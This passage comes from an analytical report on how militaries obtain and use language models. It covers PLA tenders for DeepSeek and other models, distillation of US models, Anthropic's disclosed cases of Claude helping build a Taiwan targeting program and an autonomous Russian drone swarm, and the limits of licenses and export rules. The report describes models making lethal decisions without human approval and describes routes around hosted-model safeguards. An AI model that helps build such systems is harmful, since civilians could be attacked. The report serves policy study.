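Most of the requests that name a model are for staff work. In August 2025, a PLA unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, answering questions, drafting documents, analyzing flight paths and comparing images, according to McFaul and Bresnick. The last two tasks are close to targeting support, since comparing two satellite photographs is a standard way to tell whether a missile launcher has moved.

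Other buyers wanted more aggressive uses. One asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command an "unmanned cluster", a group of uncrewed vehicles. Another wanted DeepSeek for propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range (a closed network for practicing attacks and defense) that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

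A joint investigation by two US House committees, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarized in November, describes the most recent tenders. A notice from July 10 specifies DeepSeek for a cyber range and uses the same two phrases as the Anhui notice. Either the PLA was still trying to buy the same thing sixteen months later, or this is now standard wording. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support development with both Qwen and DeepSeek. In early July it sought a locally run version of either model to help with medical records and clinical decisions.

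In a request for comments from May 2026, the PLA said it wanted to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models on an internal network with no internet connection, where staff would use them to write software and build AI agents. With four model families to choose from, the PLA doesn't depend on any one developer. If DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, the project could go ahead with the other three.

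A request for comments comes even earlier than a tender, when the buyer is still deciding what to ask for. The committees' Republican chairmen did not overstate what the notices prove, although they want to keep Chinese models out of US federal contracts. They identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

### Running the models on military hardware

Self-hosting a large model requires enough memory to hold its weights. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, slightly more than the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Running it therefore takes two such servers, which a headquarters can afford, though even one is too much for a drone to carry.

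Some PLA authors have reached the same conclusion. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, wrote that R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms. They recommended V3 as more compact, but warned that it reasons less deeply and sometimes proposes risky tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The two models are the same size, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But R1 needs more computing per answer because it writes out long chains of reasoning first, and the experts may have meant this.

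Other Chinese studies are more positive. One claims that DeepSeek is about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on drones. However, OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, and the full DeepSeek models would be much too big for a drone. Evaluations by Chinese defense research institutes found fluctuating response times and results that were hard to reproduce on a poor network, but the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. PLA researchers therefore disagree about how useful these models are.

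DeepSeek also publishes much smaller models, which are easier to host. It made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, so models with DeepSeek's name are built on weights from Alibaba or Meta. In a May 2025 tender, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100 chips to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model is built on Llama, so the laboratory was almost certainly asking for a retrained Meta model. Counts based on brand names therefore understate how often the PLA uses Llama and Qwen.

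The US has banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China since 2022, and China's government is pressing firms to buy Chinese chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven defense-linked universities cited the A100. The same institutions filed 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the PLA and its affiliates had bought their Nvidia chips before the ban.

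Chinese researchers can also transfer some of a hosted model's skill into a model they run themselves. In distillation, they put many questions to a strong model and train a smaller one on the answers. DeepSeek used this method on its own R1. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had distilled models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) adds that the resulting models are small enough to run locally. The American models' weights never left their companies' servers, but those companies could not switch off the smaller models trained on their outputs. Papers and patents are weak evidence of how good these small models are.

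### The companies in between

The PLA usually gets DeepSeek's models through a contractor rather than from DeepSeek itself. The contractor downloads the free weights, installs them on suitable servers and adds software for the task. The Jamestown Foundation found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. McFaul and colleagues studied military AI contracts as a whole, looking closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and as a group these won more contracts than state firms or research institutions did. But eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned firms or research bodies with ties to the defense sector.

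A contractor needs nothing from DeepSeek beyond the files that anyone can download, so a tender naming DeepSeek is not evidence that the company helped the PLA. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. The claim may be true, but the procurement records can't confirm it. American businesses also self-host Chinese models. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that it has neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one.

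Zhipu AI may have closer links to the military. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The PLA had asked for Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network as early as October 2024, before the DeepSeek boom.

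Contractors have strong incentives to exaggerate, as Haver notes of anyone who develops or sells such tools. Haver did not try to verify their technical claims. DataExa, a company in Xiamen, says that its Tianji military model supports more than 70 military tasks, including combat command and swarm coordination. It has also said that the platform behind Tianji combines ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM, so Tianji may be largely other developers' work with a military interface. Another contractor, TRS, says in an annual report that the PLA's National Defense University is a customer for its DeepSeek-based intelligence model. An annual report is better evidence than an advertisement because companies can be punished for misleading investors. However, the university may use the model only for teaching or research.

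Shanxi 100 Trust, a firm of 266 people, had clearance for classified projects and had won one of the largest PLA contracts in Jamestown's study. Sun reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned it from all military procurement for a year for submitting falsified documents in a bid. The ban shows that the PLA could not rely on a leading supplier's paperwork. It doesn't prove that the company's DeepSeek systems were faulty, because Sun does not say what the bid was for.

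AI also makes impressive paperwork easier to produce. Anthropic describes another China-based user who had Claude write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and criticize each draft as a hostile reviewer would. Anthropic thinks the user was linked to a Chinese arms manufacturer that hoped to sell the system to the navy. A long, polished proposal may no longer be a sign that a company has put many engineers to work on a project.

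The most believable claims of actual use are also the least dramatic. An official at AVIC's aircraft design institute in Shenyang, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that the team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. This claim is easier to believe because the official was describing the team's own work and had no DeepSeek product to sell, and because engineers all over the world use language models this way.

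### A targeting program that used Claude and a local model

Anthropic's September 2026 report provides a different kind of evidence, because the company could see a user building military software. In a case it labels GTG-17002, someone in China used Claude to develop about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and suppressing an opponent's air defenses. Electronic warfare means detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radar and communications. To support targeting, the software analyzed radars, missile sites and command posts, ranked them by value and vulnerability, and recommended which to suppress first.

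Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and Patriot missile batteries. Anthropic judged the user to be a defense researcher and found links to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences, which had also taken part in ChatBIT. It based these findings on account data and content that its safeguards had flagged. It has not published those records, so outsiders cannot verify the connection.

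The researcher also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and connected it to the program so that the model could operate the program's functions. Anthropic does not name the model or explain why the researcher used two models. The researcher likely used Claude because it wrote better code, and the local model because it could process data too sensitive to send abroad.

Anthropic does not say that the PLA adopted the program or that its rankings were accurate. It published counts of the weapons systems mentioned most often in the conversations, but cautioned that the counts reflect the researcher's interests rather than the program's capabilities. The case is strong evidence that a researcher with apparent military links built targeting software, but it provides no evidence that anyone has used the software to plan an attack.

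By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the software had gone through twelve versions. The researcher could try to replace Claude with one of the open-weight models that the PLA was already requesting for writing software on its internal networks.

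## Language models in drone swarms

Beihang University's patent filing for a DeepSeek-assisted swarm describes a method, but there is no public evidence that anyone has built the swarm. Two better-documented projects, one American and one Russian, show more clearly what a language model could do for a swarm. The model could turn a commander's words into instructions for the drones, make decisions aboard them, or help engineers write the swarm's software.

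Where the model runs depends on its job. A model that writes software can run in a data center, and one that interprets orders can run in a command post or a vehicle. But a drone that has to make its own decisions after losing its radio link must carry the model.

### Turning spoken orders into instructions

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, announced a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for software that would let one person direct a group of uncrewed vehicles. DIU's partners in the contest were the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which belongs to US Special Operations Command. DIU (2026) calls the software an "orchestrator". A commander would give an order by voice, text or touch, and the orchestrator would translate it into instructions for drones, boats and ground vehicles from different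 manufacturers.

Each drone currently needs at least one trained operator for all but the simplest tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). The guidance for entrants in the prize competition included sample orders. One was "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal formation, which is mostly a matter of geometry. Another was to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To follow that order, some part of the system has to decide what counts as a threat and keep watching for one, perhaps after jamming has cut the link to the commander.

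The organizers planned five phases over six months. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* describes software-only early phases, then work with real vehicles, then "target-related awareness and sharing", and finally "launch to termination". The last phases therefore cover finding and attacking targets as well as moving vehicles. Entrants had to pass each phase to enter the next, and DIU promised follow-on contracts to those that performed well.

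OpenAI joined two defense companies that the Pentagon had selected, rather than entering its own proposal. One of the bids came from Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles. According to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets.

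StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge* reports that OpenAI would supply only an open-source version of its technology, rather than its best models, and would help install it. That version is presumably gpt-oss, which handles only text, so another program would have to transcribe the speech first. An open-weight model suits the contest because the orchestrator may eventually have to run without cloud access, according to the guidance.

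SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI expected to work on the whole project, including the parts that OpenAI avoided. Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). It presumably thought that a voice-control system could stay within the company's limits.

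The contest was due to end in the summer, but no winner has been made public. On November 19, 2026, the Department of War announced that it had "advanced" the program and would publish the results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement doesn't include scores or describe what any entrant's software can do, so there is no public evidence yet on how reliably a language model translates orders in the field.

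Drones can coordinate an attack without a voice interface. On January 8, days before the contest opened, the Pentagon ran an experiment called Swarm Forge in which a leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost at once. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader would identify what to hit. Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. The accounts differ on whether the leader drone or a person picked the targets, which matters most for judging how autonomous the swarm was.

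### What could hold a partner to OpenAI's limits

A partner would run the open-weight model itself, so OpenAI would see only what the partner chose to share. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would ensure its tools were used in line with its policies, but did not explain how.

OpenAI could use a contract to require Applied Intuition to use the model only for translation, keep records and open them to inspection. Nobody has published such a contract, and in February OpenAI had reportedly not finalized its agreements with its partners. A contract would bind only the company that signed it, so any other entrant could download the same weights and give the model a bigger role without speaking to OpenAI. Helping with installation gives OpenAI some leverage and lets it see how the partner's system fits together, but only while its staff are involved.

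The partner could build the limit into the software, for example by letting the model issue only a few commands, such as move, hold and search, and none to attack. A mistranslation might then send a drone to the wrong place, but it could not start a strike. However, the partner controls the list of commands and can add to it, and the contest's final phases give it a reason to do so.

A model that only translates orders into drone commands can still affect who gets attacked, even if it has no authority to choose targets. Suppose an officer says, "Stop any truck that leaves the compound." The model has to turn "stop" into a specific action and "any truck" into a specific set of vehicles. If it gets either wrong, the drones may attack an ambulance.

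The Pentagon tests the entries, so it could enforce the limits itself, but it has shown little interest in suppliers' restrictions. Its agreement to use Google's Gemini models on classified networks allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. However, The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defense officials, worried about errors, want generative AI to translate commands but not control the drones. For now, their caution probably restrains OpenAI's partners more than anything OpenAI can do.

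A company can also decline to take part. Google told the government on February 11 that it was withdrawing from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, even though its proposal had been successful. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* notes that Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". Withdrawing kept Google's engineers and hosted models out of the contest, but the remaining entrants can still download Gemma, its family of open-weight models.

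### A Russian swarm with a language model aboard

The Russia-based team that Anthropic banned set out to build a swarm of explosive first-person-view drones, and wanted a language model to do much more than translate. Pilots normally fly these small aircraft through a video link and crash them into their targets. The team called the project "DronDoc" or "Serafim", and Anthropic labels the case GTG-27005.

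Claude wrote and tested the software that would let the drones share information and keep coordinating when some of them failed. It did this through Claude Code, a version of Claude that works directly on a programmer's files. It also worked on software for guiding a drone to its target by camera and for locating enemy drone operators. A separate, small language model aboard each drone was to choose whether to attack, observe or return to base, and could attack without human approval.

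Anthropic does not name the onboard model. It was very probably open-weight, because a freelance team could hardly have trained a language model from scratch, and a hosted model could not have worked without a data link. The team rented a computer with graphics chips for training models.

The team clearly intended the system for attacks in Ukraine. It trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine that it had collected online, sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and put Russian equipment on a do-not-attack list. One target class was "person". Anthropic's description includes no class for civilians, although the missions were set around front-line cities in Ukraine and the demonstrations repeatedly used the same strike point in Donetsk Oblast.

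The project was much less mature than its design suggests. The team had run the software in simulation, loaded low-level code onto real development boards, set up small computers of the kind a drone might carry, and linked a simulation over a radio-style mesh network. Anthropic reports no flight by a real swarm and no attack. It also does not report how often the onboard model chose correctly in simulation, so it is unclear whether the model worked or was any better than fixed rules at choosing among three behaviors.

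The team started in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had disrupted the activity in its report by the end of August, so the team worked with Claude for at most three and a half months. That is quick for a small team attempting so many components. But the team already had hardware and knew how to use it, and Claude mainly spared it from hiring more programmers. Anthropic found existing hardware and expertise in all four of its weapons-development cases.

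### Memory, speed and power

The Russian team chose a small model because a drone can't carry a large one. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters, or weights, multiplied by the bytes used to store each. Developers often train models with two bytes per parameter, and users then compress them to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, a 20-billion-parameter model needs about 10 gigabytes. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1.4 terabytes, or 140 times as much.

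| Model size | Memory at half a byte per parameter | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | 0.9 GB | A small drone computer with 8 GB |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | The same computer, with less room for other software |
| 20 billion (about the size of gpt-oss-20b) | 10 GB | A drone computer with 16 GB |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek R1) | 336 GB | A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips |
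| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

These figures cover only the weights. The model also needs memory for the text or images it is processing, and the drone needs memory for navigation and its cameras.

A model that fits in memory may still be too slow, because the chip has to read the weights it uses from memory for each token. If those weights fill 10 gigabytes and the memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, the model can generate at most ten tokens a second, so a 40-token answer takes at least four seconds. Some models, including gpt-oss-20b, are faster because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but all the weights still have to be in memory.

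Measurements on real boards show similar delays. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), the fastest text-generating model on a drone-class board took about four seconds per decision, and another took about seventeen. At 60 kilometers an hour, a drone covers nearly 70 meters in four seconds and about 280 meters in seventeen. The researchers were considering the models for occasional mission decisions, not flight control. For example, a drone in strong wind might have to reconsider its route, and it would follow the old plan while it waited for an answer. They recommend testing the models under deadlines while the board is also running vision and navigation, as it would be in flight.

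Larger models do worse on such hardware. In simulated flights reported in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026), an 11-billion-parameter model took more than 31 seconds on average to respond. A compressed model with 1.8 billion parameters was quick enough to complete 80 percent of its missions. That rate may be acceptable for an inexpensive scout drone, but a commander would be unlikely to trust a weapon with it.

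Power is also a constraint, because the computer and the motors share a battery. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) gives drones' energy budgets as 90 to 260 watt-hours per kilogram. A half-kilogram battery storing 100 watt-hours would keep a drone whose motors draw 200 watts in the air for 30 minutes. A computer drawing 25 watts would cut that to about 27 minutes. One drawing 130 watts, the maximum for Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, would cut it to about 18, and its weight would shorten the flight further. However, a drone that does its own computing sends fewer radio signals, which makes it harder to detect.

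Engineers can avoid some of these limits by splitting the work. The survey *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026) describes systems in which a language model plans on a ground station or in the cloud and a simpler program aboard the drone carries out the plan. But the drone then depends on its communications link again. According to the survey, current language models need more computing power than light drones can carry, and even compressed models struggle to keep up with real-time flight.

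### What drones in the field use

Much of the autonomy already in the field comes from small vision models rather than language models. A small object detector may have three million parameters, which take up six megabytes at two bytes each. It can check many camera images every second and keep a drone pointed at a vehicle the operator has selected, even if jamming cuts the link during the final approach. It can't interpret an order or work out why a vehicle has turned around, but most attacks don't require that.

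People still make most of the decisions. Ukraine uses drones on a huge scale, but humans still oversee decisions to attack, and full autonomy remains a goal, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* likewise describes mostly narrow AI applications that help people process data, and drones that still rely heavily on their pilots.

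In 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organization, examined whether general-purpose models could change this. Its *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* concludes that these models cannot yet match human drone operators. Small models respond quickly but can't handle many complicated battlefield decisions. Large models can reason about such decisions but are too slow for many drone tasks and have not proved reliable in changing conditions.

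OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass a drone-operation test by the company Andon Labs (Bloj, 2026, *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*). But it is a hosted model, so a drone relying on it would need a working link to OpenAI's servers. According to TechSpot, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official who supports military use of AI, warns that it is hard to verify that military models behave reliably when civilian ones sometimes fail at online shopping.

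GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before a model as capable as today's best can fit aboard most drones, if hardware limits and the trend toward more efficient models continue. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 1.4 terabytes, and a model of equal ability would have to be about 22 times smaller to fit in the 64 gigabytes of a large drone computer. That is between four and five halvings, which would take about three years at one halving every eight months, or just over one year at one every three months. Most small drones carry much less than 64 gigabytes, so fitting such a model aboard them would take longer.

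The estimate covers only what a drone could physically carry. A model that fits might still be too slow or unreliable to use, and by then the best models in data centers will have improved further. GovAI expects armed forces to run their most advanced autonomy at first on computers outside the drones, or aboard small numbers of large, expensive drones, while mass-produced drones use less advanced autonomy. An arrangement like Swarm Forge's would fit that pattern, because only the leader would need a powerful computer and the attack drones could stay cheap.

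GovAI also expects militaries to field less reliable systems anyway, especially for nonlethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly troops. The Russian team was less cautious, designing a system that let a small model make lethal decisions in an area with both civilians and friendly troops.

Nvidia's Jetson boards are the most widely deployed chips for computing aboard drones, which offers some control over the hardware. But GovAI notes that the boards are also used in China and Russia, and that competitors advertise cheaper or more efficient alternatives. A developer that publishes a small model therefore can't count on a shortage of chips to keep the model off drones.

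### Writing the software

These hardware limits don't apply to a model that helps engineers write a swarm's software. It can run on servers far from the front, take minutes to answer and use as much power as the building supplies. Programmers can also test the code it writes before putting it on a drone. A team that can rent a few large servers can run even Kimi K3.

American developers also still have some control over the use of their models for coding, because their best coding models are hosted. Anthropic banned the Russian team's accounts, which ended the team's access to Claude. But Claude had been saving its code directly into the team's own files, so the team kept everything written up to that point, along with the onboard model.

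Others steal the software, as did a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The group used AI throughout its hacking operations, which most often targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, including who supplied its parts. The drone technology that seemed to interest it most was control and vision software, which drones in the field already depend on.

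American drone makers face the same restrictions as Anthropic's banned users. According to GovAI, safeguards on leading hosted models make it harder to write code for military autonomy with them, and drone makers cannot fine-tune those models on military data. Open-weight models remove both obstacles, but the strongest are Chinese. Partly for this reason, GovAI argues that vetted American defense firms should get coding tools with fewer restrictions.

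## What license terms can forbid and whom they bind

People who download a model's weights avoid the host's safeguards, but the weights usually come with a license that sets conditions on their use. Meta, DeepSeek and MiniMax have all used their licenses to ban military use at some point. Other developers choose standard open-source licenses, which cannot contain such a ban. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not approve licenses that exclude a field of work.

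### What the licenses forbid

Everyone who uses Llama 4 accepts Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. It forbids activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", including military uses, warfare, espionage and weapon development. Users also agree not to let others do these things, so a software company can't avoid the ban by building a product on Llama and selling it to an army. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and Meta's policy for Llama 3 have the same military clause.

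Meta's policy lists military use as an example of activities that could kill or injure someone, so an army's lawyer could argue that summarizing supply reports is allowed because it endangers nobody. Meta could answer that the list covers all military use. ChatBIT, which answers questions about public information, would be a borderline case. Another clause forbids users from removing safety measures, so a team that trained away Llama's refusals would break the policy however it used the model.

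DeepSeek's first license was much clearer. Its list of forbidden uses, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, includes "For military use in any way". The license is dated October 23, 2023 (DeepSeek, 2023), more than a year before the PLA's interest in the company's models rose sharply. The full text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's catalog of software licenses, applies the same restrictions to derivatives of the model, so fine-tuning did not lift the ban.

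DeepSeek dropped its ban on military use when it released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, noted that V2 and V3 had come under DeepSeek's own license, while the company described R1 as "now MIT licensed for clear open access". DeepSeek released an updated V3 under the same MIT license that March.

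NORINCO unveiled its DeepSeek-powered vehicle weeks after DeepSeek dropped the ban from R1. The timing doesn't show that DeepSeek did this to please the army, because the MIT license also made R1 more attractive to ordinary businesses. The ban also didn't visibly deter anyone. It still covered the original V3 in February 2025, when military buyers were already asking for DeepSeek products, and there is no sign that the company objected.

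A base model's license terms also carry over to models that other developers make from it. Meta's ban on military use would therefore apply to "DeepSeek-70B", the Llama-based model that a PLA laboratory asked for, even though DeepSeek itself no longer bans such use.

The Chinese company MiniMax put an even broader ban in the license for its MiniMax-Text-01 model. Users may not "in any way associate with any military purpose", and disputes go to arbitration in Singapore. In May 2026, the PLA included MiniMax among the model families it wanted for its internal network. Some later MiniMax models have more permissive licenses, so the ban may not cover the versions the PLA wanted.

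OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, another standard open-source license, with a very short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. The policy does not forbid use on edge devices, so EdgeRunner needed no permission. Alibaba also uses Apache 2.0 for the Qwen3 models. It released some earlier Qwen models under its own license, which required very large companies to ask for permission but did not exclude armies.

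Google wrote its own terms for the first three generations of Gemma. They forbid illegal and dangerous uses but not military use as such. Google also reserved the right to restrict a user's access "remotely or otherwise" if it believed the user had broken the terms, but it has no technical way to restrict the use of a copy on someone else's computer. With Gemma 4, in 2026, Google switched to the Apache 2.0 license.

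Moonshot's conditions for its Kimi models mostly concern money and credit. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot's only addition to the MIT license for K2 was that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. The K3 license requires a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use, and Willison points out that the company calls the model "open weight" rather than "open source". A PLA unit that ran K3 on its own network to write software would probably not be a commercial user. A contractor that installed K3 for the unit might be, so Moonshot could have a claim against the contractor but not against the army.

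These agreements also make Moonshot more exposed to US sanctions. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that an American cloud company that signs a contract to offer K3 is clearly doing business with Moonshot. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, that contract would become illegal. An American defense contractor that wanted to sell a product based on K3 would face the same problem.

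| Model | License | Terms on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | Meta's own | Forbidden, unless Meta grants an exception |
| DeepSeek V2 and the original V3 | DeepSeek's own | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | No restriction |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax's own | Forbidden |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | No specific restriction; users must obey the law |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |
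| Gemma 1 to 3 | Google's own | No general ban; dangerous and illegal uses forbidden |
| Kimi K2 | MIT, with a naming requirement | No restriction |

### ChatBIT and Meta's exceptions

ChatBIT is the best public test of a license's military ban, because its developers named the Meta model they used and two of them worked for the Chinese army. Meta told Reuters that the army's use of its models was unauthorized and broke its acceptable use policy. It also said that a single outdated model was irrelevant next to China's own spending on AI. Meta announced no legal action, and no lawsuit over ChatBIT is publicly known.

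Meta's legal position was weaker than its statement suggested. Meta introduced its acceptable use policy with Llama 2, but ChatBIT's developers almost certainly used the first Llama. That model's separate research license also prohibited military use, and Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. But someone posted the weights online about a week after the release. If the ChatBIT team used a leaked copy, it may never have agreed to any terms. Meta got the software site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the leaked weights, but other copies stayed in circulation.

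On November 4, 2024, three days after the Reuters story appeared, Meta announced that it had changed its rules to let US defense and national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. Its partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI and Oracle, which was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Meta extended the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to NATO and more countries, including France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

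Meta had probably been planning the change already, although the timing made it look like a response to ChatBIT. Meta could hardly have lined up more than a dozen companies in three days.

The exceptions do not appear in the public policy. The policy for Llama 4, which Meta released five months after the announcement, still forbids military use and does not mention American or allied forces. Meta's named partners presumably have written permission. A small American drone company not among them has only a public policy that forbids its work and a press announcement suggesting that Meta wouldn't object. If Meta ever sued, the company could point to the announcement, but a cautious lawyer would tell it to ask Meta for permission first.

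Meta also does not license Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to companies based in the European Union. All the Llama 4 models it has released are multimodal, so a German arms maker would need an exception to this rule as well as to the military ban.

Before November 2024, Meta's ban on military use mainly held back companies that Meta was later willing to supply. Scale AI announced Defense Llama on the day Meta changed its position, so it had evidently already built the model and was waiting for permission. The ChatBIT team had published its paper months earlier without asking permission.

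### What a developer needs to enforce a ban

To enforce a military ban, a developer has to learn of the breach, prove that the user has its model, find someone it can sue, and obtain an order that stops the use. Each of these steps is hard when the weights have been published.

Developers often depend on other people to tell them about a breach. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, and the model itself sent Meta no information about ChatBIT. Outsiders know little about what developers do with such reports. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published the uses they forbid, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any reason when they took action.

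A developer can easily prove that its model was used when researchers name the base model in a paper, as the ChatBIT team did. If they don't, the developer may have to test a model that it cannot access. A court can order a company to hand over its training records, but the developer first needs enough evidence to bring a case.

The developer also needs a legal claim. The simplest is breach of contract, but it works only against someone who agreed to the terms, and a person who copies the files from a colleague may not have. A copyright claim doesn't require agreement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that a user who ignores the conditions of an open-source license can be liable for copyright infringement. But American copyright protects only works with a human author, and the numbers in a model come from an automated training process, so it is unclear whether anyone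 owns a copyright in them. Under either claim, damages would be difficult to calculate because the developer gives the model away.

Armies have extra legal protection. US law generally shields foreign governments from lawsuits unless the case concerns their commercial activities, and an army institute that builds an intelligence tool for itself is not obviously doing business. Even if Meta won such a case in California, it would need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment in China. A company can sue the US government for copyright infringement in a special court, but it can only win money, not an order to stop. The same rule covers contractors working with the government's authorization. An American developer therefore couldn't force the Pentagon to delete a model, even if the developer's ban on military use and its copyright were both valid.

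The table below applies these requirements to a rival state's military laboratory, a publicly traded defense contractor, and an anonymous armed group.

| What the developer needs | Rival state's laboratory | Contractor listed on a stock exchange | Anonymous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the breach | Likely only if researchers publish or someone leaks | Annual reports, advertising and former employees may reveal it | Very unlikely |
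| Proof of which model | Simple if a paper names it; otherwise very hard | A court can order the company to hand over records | Investigators would need to capture a device |
| A defendant in reach of a court | Immune from most suits abroad, and protected at home | Yes, wherever it has offices or assets | No known name or address |
| A remedy that works on copies | None on a closed military network | An order to delete the model, with fines for disobedience | Websites can remove downloads, but the group keeps its copy |

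The contractor is the only one of the three that a court could realistically stop, and only if the license contains a ban and the developer wants to enforce it. The Chinese company TRS, for example, tells its investors that the PLA's National Defense University uses its DeepSeek-based intelligence model. That statement could alert DeepSeek to the military use and serve as evidence of it, and a Chinese court could easily take action against the company. But if TRS used R1, it did not breach the license, because R1's MIT license allows military use. If it used the original V3, whose license bans military use, DeepSeek would have to bring a case that embarrassed the Chinese army, which no Chinese company is likely to do.

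A ban on military use has some effect even without a lawsuit. Large Western companies have lawyers who check licenses, and their customers may ask for written proof that a product complies, so a license clause can be enough to make these companies rule out a model. It has no such effect on a group that doesn't expect the developer to sue.

### US export rules

Export law could reach some people whom a license can't, because the government enforces it and violations can be crimes. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. They exclude published, unclassified software and technology, where "published" means that the public can obtain it and is free to pass it on. The separate rules for weapons technology, known as ITAR, similarly exclude information in the public domain.

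An American company can therefore put a model on a public website without an export license, even though it knows people in China and Russia will download it. If the company sent the same weights privately to a Chinese military laboratory, it could not rely on the exclusion and might well be breaking the law.

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the first US export control written specifically for model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and explicitly excluded models with published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The exclusion for published software is much older and does not depend on this rule.

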